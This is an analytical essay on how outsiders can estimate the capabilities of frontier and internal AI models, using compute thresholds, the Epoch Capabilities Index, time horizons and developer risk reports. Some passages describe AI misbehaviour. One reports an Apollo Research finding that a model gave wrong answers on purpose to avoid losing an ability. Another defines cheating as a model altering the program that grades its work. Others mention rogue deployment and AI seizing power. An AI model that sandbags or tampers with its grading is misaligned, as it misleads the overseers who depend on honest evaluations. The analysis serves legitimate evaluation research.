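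A compute threshold is more useful for catching the first model to reach a new ability than for catching the models that follow. The first has often needed a great deal of compute, though GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show that it needn't be the largest model. Models trained with less compute then catch up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and a threshold can give regulators some warning during that interval. Lowering the threshold to catch later models would soon become impractical, since Puri found that ordinary business and scientific uses, such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures, need more compute than the harmful campaigns he studied.

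## Benchmark results as a measure of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. Unlike training compute, which is an input to development, a benchmark score describes what the finished model can do. But scores can be hard to compare across models because developers choose different tests. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and it no longer distinguishes between them. An outsider may have three published results for a closed model, none of them on tests its competitors took.

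### From scattered scores to one index

The ECI avoids this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. If the same models consistently do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, then B is harder, and a model tested only on B can be compared with one tested only on A. The idea comes from item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

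The expected score *p* of model *m* on benchmark *b* is a logistic function, written σ, of capability minus difficulty, multiplied by a slope:

$$p = \sigma(x), \qquad x = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

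A steep benchmark separates models well near its own difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this to how little the questions vary in difficulty. Varying the difficulty more widens the range the test covers but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress. The fit uses no data on compute or release dates, so an analyst can compare a model's ECI with its compute without circular reasoning.

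### Placing a closed model from two scores

Suppose a developer publishes two results for a closed model, 65% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the score. WeirdML puts the model at 145.4 + 0.619/0.08, or 153.1, and ARC-AGI puts it at 145.4 + 0.847/0.21, or 149.4.

To combine the two, the analyst needs to know how noisy each one is. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter around the expected value with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. This example uses a $\sigma_b$ of ten percentage points for both tests, an invented but plausible value. Dividing the standard deviation by the slope of the curve, $\alpha p(1-p)$, converts it into ECI points, giving 5.2 for WeirdML and 2.1 for ARC-AGI. The combined estimate weights each result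 by one over the square of its noise.

| Published scores | Estimated ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 149.9 | 146.8–153.1 | 6.4 |
| ARC-AGI only | 149.4 | 146.0–152.9 | 6.8 |
| WeirdML only | 153.1 | 144.5–161.8 | 17.2 |

Removing the WeirdML score barely changes the interval around the capability estimate, while removing the ARC-AGI score makes it nearly three times as wide. With WeirdML alone, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. High scores are also uninformative, since a score of 97% on ARC-AGI alone would place the model's capability only to within about nine points either way.

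Real intervals are even wider, because the example treats difficulties and slopes as known exactly. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Even with this rule, its May 2026 estimate for GPT-5.5 was 158.2, with a 90% interval of 155.4 to 165.8.

### Time horizons

An ECI of 155 doesn't correspond to any particular list of tasks. A time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers estimated how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the same shape as the ECI's:

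$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\beta_m[\ln h_m - \ln t])$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, $h_m$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta_m$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between them on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. Their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the length of task the model could handle differs about elevenfold between the two ends of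 the WeirdML-only interval.

The conversion is based on models that METR could measure well, and the newest models are harder to measure. METR reported three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who quotes one should mention the other two.

### Observational scaling laws

Researchers who want to know how an ability grows with compute normally train a series of models of increasing size, which outsiders can't afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead analysed about a hundred existing models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the variation in their benchmark scores. Within a family of models built the same way, these factors rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The researchers then used the factors to predict results on harder tasks, including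 GPT-4's performance as an agent, from simpler tests.

For an outsider this is attractive, since it connects the scores a developer publishes with abilities nobody outside has tested. But the relation differs from family to family. Ho and colleagues wrote it as

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. They estimated *k* at 0.18 for Meta's first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. These look like small differences, but they translate into very different rates of efficiency improvement, from about fourfold a year using Llama 2 to about twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The central estimate was sixfold. If *k* can change this much between one company's own generations, an outsider has little basis for choosing a value for an unreleased model from another company.

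The other limit is that new training methods can change the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the capability trend as of September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They also searched for sudden changes of pace and detected an acceleration in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. However, the same search falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so it is more useful for suggesting where to look than for proving that progress accelerated.

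### Whether a general score predicts dangerous capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined dozens of models and found that many benchmarks meant to measure safety track general ability. Generally stronger models also scored higher on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a general score does carry information about danger. However, the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any two tests would correlate across such a group. An outsider usually wants to compare an unreleased model with the best released ones, and a correlation across the whole range can hide large differences between models of similar strength.

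Cybersecurity has the best recent evidence. The general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 (*Domain-specific ECI*). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an earlier version of this index and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Extending the trend in cyber scores would therefore have predicted Mythos Preview's abilities more than half a year later than they appeared.

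The Cyber ECI can reveal a jump in hacking ability, but it can't show whether that ability grows faster than, say, mathematical ability over several years, because Epoch AI rescales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Even "cyber" is too broad a category for some purposes. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure exploit writing, where Mythos Preview improved greatly. Epoch AI looked for an unsaturated benchmark of finding weaknesses in source code and found none. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the count doesn't show how much better the model was.

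For autonomy, the fit between general capability and time horizon is encouraging, though METR's tasks are mostly software work. A general score helps least in biology. None of the 38 benchmarks in the original index tests laboratory work, and a model that answers multiple-choice questions well might be a poor guide for a novice in the lab.

Specialisation adds to the uncertainty in every domain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, on which Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A company that trained an internal model mainly for hacking could therefore have a dangerous system with an unremarkable general score.

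### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag of open-weight models is the time since closed models first performed as well as the best open ones do now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated the average general lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or eight ECI points, by May 2026. The lag is longer in cyber. An entry of 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI estimates 4–7 months, and Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

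| Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| General ECI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research's cyber time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8–10 months |

The difference between the four-month lag in general capability and the 6–7 month lag in cyber probably reflects a real weakness of open models at hacking, but other factors may explain part of it. The two estimates were made almost five months apart and involve different models. The lag also depends on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5 scored 150.0 eight months earlier and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag is eight months or five depending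 on which is treated as Kimi K2.6's equal. The uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's score is larger than the difference between the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores.

A single benchmark can hide how far a model lags behind the leaders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym gives a model the description of a known vulnerability and asks for code that makes the program crash. Epoch AI had already concluded that this benchmark was essentially saturated, partly because some descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. On ExploitBench, which still separates the leading models, GLM-5.3 scored below both. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had likewise found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best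 open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

A model that lags by half a year can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The choice of measure also affects whether a gap between developers persists. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues compared developers whose spending on compute grows exponentially with developers who spend a fixed amount and benefit only from better chips and methods (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026). They proved that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a maximum, under mild conditions, the gap shrinks to zero only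 if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Time horizons grow faster than that, so the gap persists when capability is measured by time horizon.

Two models that succeed at 99% and 99.9% of individual steps look nearly equal on a benchmark of single steps. On a task that requires a hundred independent steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. If the danger depends on reliability over long tasks, outsiders who compare scores near the top of a benchmark will underestimate the gap between the models.

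### What distorts published scores

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, so a model may have partly memorized them. The last two rows of the table suggest that this matters, because open models were 4–6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private tests, whose questions are not freely available. These estimates come from a comparison with about 110 data points. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds about five percentage points apart and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one.

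The most likely explanation for the gap between public and private results is that developers of open models train more heavily on public tests or similar material. But testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions confidential, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models. The gap therefore isn't a direct measure of contamination.

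Ho and colleagues found less cause for concern when they tested the ECI itself. They divided recent benchmarks into those that at least one major developer had publicly reported and those that none had. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and random divisions often produced differences nearly as large. This doesn't rule out gaming, since one public report is a crude sign that developers were optimising for a test. Keeping the questions private doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model can gain from practising the same kind of task without seeing the questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

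Developers also choose which scores to publish. If a company runs ten benchmarks and reports the four scores most inflated by chance, those scores will be about 0.9 standard deviations too high on average. With the noise levels from the worked example, this adds 1.9 ECI points if all the tests are like ARC-AGI and 4.7 points, or about four months of progress, if they are all like WeirdML. Selecting tests that suit a specialised model can add more. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. Outsiders can seldom do either for an internal model or a restricted release.

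Differences in elicitation can be larger than any of these effects. Lyptus Research measured a cyber time horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex when it could use two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus Research estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the extra tokens equals ten months of progress. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget.

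The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. For one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while many other benchmarks allow one attempt. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would score 93% under OpenAI's rule if the attempts were independent. Epoch AI can still use such results by treating each set of rules as a separate benchmark, but an outsider who compares the two percentages directly will be badly misled.

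Models can also score below their actual ability. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), models doing an arithmetic task read documents stating that a good result would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave more wrong answers than it otherwise did. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might do the same, and an outsider who sees only the final score couldn't tell deliberate failure from inability.

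Cheating usually raises a model's score. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the program that marks its work. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 62.5% if the tester discards those tasks. The difference between 50% and 70% is four ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and more than ten, or about nine months of progress, on one with WeirdML's slope. None of these rules is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly.

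## How far internal models are ahead of released ones

Compute estimates and benchmark scores both depend on some trace of the model, and an internal model often leaves none. Outsiders can still roughly estimate its capability by working out how capable the best released models should be today, then adding the internal lead, which is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of the best released one.

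### Estimating capability without a score

Suppose the best released model had an ECI of $C_0$ when someone last measured it reliably, *t* years ago. If scores rise by *r* points a year and the internal lead is *L* years, the estimate for the best internal model is

$$C_{\text{internal}} = C_0 + r\,t + r\,L$$

If the last reliable score was 160, measured four months ago, and scores rise by 15 points a year (close to Epoch AI's figure of 14), the best released model should now score about 165. If internal models are six months ahead, the best one would score 172.5.

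The lead of internal models over released ones is the hardest quantity to estimate. Companies rarely announce when staff began using a model, so outsiders rely on the few cases where the dates became public. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is a minimum for Mythos, because the announcement didn't give the public access. The delay can't be measured for models that developers never release, and those may have the largest leads.

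How far internal models are ahead depends as much on the pace of improvement as on the release delay. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the same multiple applied to the public index, its growth would rise from 15 points a year to 28.5.

| Internal lead | ECI points at 15 a year | ECI points at 28.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
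| Six weeks | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Three months | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 14.3 |

In the example, the faster pace also raises the estimate for today's best released model, to 169.5. The internal model could be between about 167 (slow pace, six weeks) and 184 (fast pace, six months). That range covers more than a year of progress at the old pace.

To allow for this spread, suppose an outsider considers the two rates equally likely and gives a 40% chance to a six-week lead, 40% to three months and 20% to six months. The lead then averages about 5 points, but has a 40% chance of being 7 points or more.

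Extending the public trend also requires choosing a curve. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. An outsider who draws one straight line through all the models since 2023 will probably underestimate the next ones.

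### Why released models reveal an acceleration late

Imagine a company that releases every model exactly *L* years after finishing it. While it improves at a steady rate *r*, its lead stays at *rL* points. If its pace suddenly rises to *a* times the old rate, the lead begins to grow at once. After *s* years, for any *s* up to *L*, the lead is

$$rL + (a-1)\,r\,s$$

When a company's internal progress speeds up, the first models it releases afterward were finished before the acceleration, so they stay on the old trend. If the company releases models six months after finishing them, and its progress accelerates 1.9-fold from 15 points a year, the lead of its internal models over its released ones grows from 7.5 to 14.3 points in six months. Outsiders can't see this growth from the released models.

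Even after the faster models start to come out, outsiders need time to distinguish the change from noise. The released models rise above the old trend by 13.5 points a year, so they take almost three months to exceed it by 3 points, which is about the smaller of the two margins in Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5. An outsider with perfect information about released models might therefore not learn of the acceleration until almost nine months after it began.

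### What METR could see in early 2026

Four companies gave METR access to their best internal models for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. They also supplied the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning) and non-public information about the pace of progress. METR evaluated public models for the same report.

METR therefore had much of what it would need to measure the internal lead, but neither its executive summary nor its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a figure for it. The exercise was meant to judge whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

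METR did describe what the agents could do. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or searching for vulnerabilities. They did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. METR didn't compare these results with those of the best released models, so the findings are compatible with a lead of several months or with almost no lead at all.

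The timing would complicate any comparison. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed. At 15 points a year, public models would have gained about 2.6 points in those nine weeks, more than a six-week lead would amount to. An internal model from March that only matched the best publicly documented models in May could still have been well ahead of public models when METR tested it.

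### Anthropic's progress with the internal models included

METR's second assessment covered only Anthropic but went much deeper. According to METR's list, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, figures on spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

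METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. By Anthropic's measurements, its best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is close to the pace of the public index, but points on the two indices aren't interchangeable, so a score of 155 may not represent the same ability on both. METR avoids this problem by comparing growth rates within one index, which is why its main result is a ratio.

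METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the statistical uncertainty in the benchmark trend. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. METR attached no probability to 1.3 and 3, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) presents them as the limits of a range and thezvi labels them a confidence interval.

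Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An outsider estimating how far Google's internal models are ahead of its released ones, for example, has more reason to start from 1.4 than from 1.9.

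Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its own estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The table applies each multiple to a starting pace of 15 points a year.

| Estimate | Multiple | Points a year | Six-month lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 21 | 10.5 |
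| Lower end of METR's 95% interval | 1.5 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| METR, with new unreleased models | 1.9 | 28.5 | 14.3 |
| Upper end of METR's 95% interval | 2.8 | 42 | 21 |

The unreleased models add only 1.5 points to the estimate of a six-month lead, and the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. But they matter for the shape of the trend. Thezvi argues that the newer internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, according to thezvi. Anthropic's own measurements gave that view some support in the spring, when the released model Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one AECI point above the old trend and Mythos Preview was almost six points above it.

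Where the analyst places the start of the acceleration can matter even more. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in the spring, it found an acceleration of 1.86 with the start at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the start at Opus 4.6, the next major version. With the later start, the new trend depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR had several more models to work with by the autumn, so its estimate depends less on one unusual result.

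Outsiders who add a leaked internal score to a chart of public scores can also make progress look faster than it was. Suppose a company's models have always improved by 15 points a year, and the company has always released them six months after finishing them. Over the past year, its released models gained 15 points. Its best internal model is 7.5 points further ahead, so an analyst who plots that model at today's date sees a gain of 22.5 points in a year, 1.5 times the true rate. Dating every model by the same event, such as the end of training, avoids this error, but outsiders seldom know when that was.

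METR acknowledged other limits, according to Infobae. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The estimate could be too low in future if Anthropic automates more of its research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If this is right, extrapolating from a company's chips and data centres would miss most of the change.

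### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic for redaction. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, the detailed description of the data METR had used, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusion that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but readers can't examine the reasons.

METR stated which of its conclusions depended on redacted material and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing the full report might not settle the matter.

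Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for the findings, since they were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, but it isn't an independent check because Anthropic supplied the data.

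The public version gives a growth rate for Anthropic's models but does not give their lead over the best released model, so outsiders still have to estimate the delay.

### Model 2 and the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic gave a more direct indication of its lead in the risk report it published on 14 August 2026. The report covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It describes a model, codenamed Model 2, that Anthropic planned to use only inside the company. Anthropic called it somewhat more capable than its earlier Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, but a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

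On the AECI, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi equates this lead with about a month of progress but suspects it understates the difference. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own research and so didn't give it a broad set of general skills. He also notes a big jump over Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

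If he is right, Model 2 has a small lead in general ability and a larger one in AI research. An outsider who adds a month of ECI progress would get the general lead roughly right but badly underestimate the research lead, which matters more for risks from automated research.

A developer's risk report is good evidence that an internal model exists, since a company has little reason to invent one, but it is weaker evidence of how far ahead the model is. In August, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated and so couldn't measure the lead.

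Anthropic also described its progress more cautiously to the public than in private. In its public report, it said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

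"Below two" and "about two" are almost the same estimate, but they give readers different impressions. When a developer offers a reassuring limit, an outsider can correct for this by assuming the true value may be close to it.

Risk reports can also become outdated quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the public evidence on capabilities that METR used to review Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. That evidence was about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had started using the much stronger Mythos Preview before the end of that month.

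### Mathematical results, leaks and staff accounts

A new mathematical proof is unusual evidence because outsiders can check it without access to the model that produced it. If a company credits an unreleased model with a correct proof that no released model can find, the unreleased model has almost certainly done something new. For example, Pachocki's essay on log-perplexity links one model to groundbreaking mathematical results.

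The size of the lead is much harder to infer. The company chooses which results to announce, and outsiders may not know how many problems the model attempted, how much run-time compute it used or how much mathematicians helped. If a released model solves a given problem in 1% of attempts, a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. A company that can afford those attempts may get an impressive proof without having a better model. Mathematical results are also unusually easy to verify, so an advance there may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

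Leaks and interviews can reveal models that a company hasn't announced. Enough people told Mills about far more powerful internal models that one person's exaggeration is unlikely to explain the story, but "far more powerful" can't be converted into index points. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than their colleagues are.

Staff also use these models with more compute than the public gets. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own models as the public does. His figure is a loose guess, but an employee who compares an internal system that has ample compute with an ordinary subscription is still judging the extra compute along with the better model.

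Employee surveys of productivity gains from internal models are hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual speedups don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

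A short calculation shows how 12-fold gains could fit with progress that merely doubles. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With *f* at 52%, the overall speed is 1.9 times the original if *k* is 12 and 1.8 times if *k* is 6. Doubling *k*, the reported gain, barely changes the result because the unassisted work takes up most of the remaining time. The 52% was chosen to match METR's estimate, so the calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible, not that either is correct.

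More careful surveys have had problems too. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. A single positive answer could reflect the model's ability or the researcher's enthusiasm.

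Outside experts sometimes compare the companies using such fragments. *My picture of the present in AI* ranks Anthropic first for how much AI speeds up its engineers, followed by OpenAI and then, at some distance, Google DeepMind. This ranking is one person's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that internal models are equally far ahead at every company. Well-informed people have also been wrong about the pace. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

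### Whether delaying release widens the lead

If a company holds a model back but continues development, its internal lead grows by the length of the delay. Four extra months add 5 ECI points to the lead at the old pace and 9.5 at the faster one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Mythos Preview had been in internal use for four months, argues that such delays can make the world less safe. It recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

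The argument concerns the danger that an AI system seizes power for itself or that a small group uses AI to do so. In both cases, the decisive moment may come well before release, when a company lets an internal model automate AI research. A model that has harmful goals or serves only a few people could shape its successors before the safety test that precedes public release. People outside the company would also have less time to understand what AI can do, and fewer people could use the best systems for safety research or defence.

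The most obvious reply is that a public model gives criminals the same access as everyone else. AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the longer-term effect unclear, since gradual releases teach people about the risks and give more defenders access. It also acknowledges that the balance depends on the harm. Attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, which makes the case for delay stronger in biology.

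Another objection is that releasing a model speeds up AI development elsewhere. Competitors can use it in their own research or train on its outputs, which shortens the time available for safety work. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release but guesses that the benefits are larger. METR's finding that AI use drives most of Anthropic's acceleration strengthens both sides, because it suggests that a company gains a lot from using a model privately and that competitors would gain a lot from using it too.

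Delaying a release may also help politically, because a company or government that agrees to the delay may find it easier to accept limits on internal use later. AI Futures Notes considers this very possible, but asks people who support delays for this reason to acknowledge that reason, at least to themselves.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a company does with the model before releasing it. If the company keeps the model out of its research and uses the delay for testing and security, the lead in months still grows, but the model doesn't help build its successor. If the company uses the model to speed up its research, the delay still protects the public from misuse of that model, but the model helps the company build a stronger one. Outsiders can see that a release is late, but they usually can't tell how the company is using the model.

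## From capability to the probability of harm

To estimate risk, an outsider who knew an internal model's capability perfectly would still need $P(H \mid c, z)$, the chance of harm given what the model can do, how it behaves and how people use it. Analysts have two main ways to estimate this term. They can build a risk model by dividing the path to harm into steps and putting a number on each. Or they can describe a capability to experts and ask how likely the harm would be if an AI model had it. Both methods depend heavily on human judgement because data on harm AI has already caused are scarce.

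AI companies' safety frameworks usually assess only capability. They set a threshold for what a model can do and prescribe precautions for models that cross it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that this measures only the source of the risk. Without an estimate of the harm, it is hard to tell whether the precautions are sufficient.

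### How SaferAI builds a risk model

Murray and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They applied their method to cybercrime and cyber espionage in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

SaferAI began by choosing scenarios. It described each one by its attacker, target and type of attack, which gave hundreds of combinations. It removed the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power stations, and favoured attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help. The nine remaining scenarios range from amateur phishing, through ransomware attacks on small firms, to espionage by the most capable states.

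SaferAI then writes the yearly damage from each scenario as a product:

$$R = N \times A \times \Big(\prod_i p_i\Big) \times D$$

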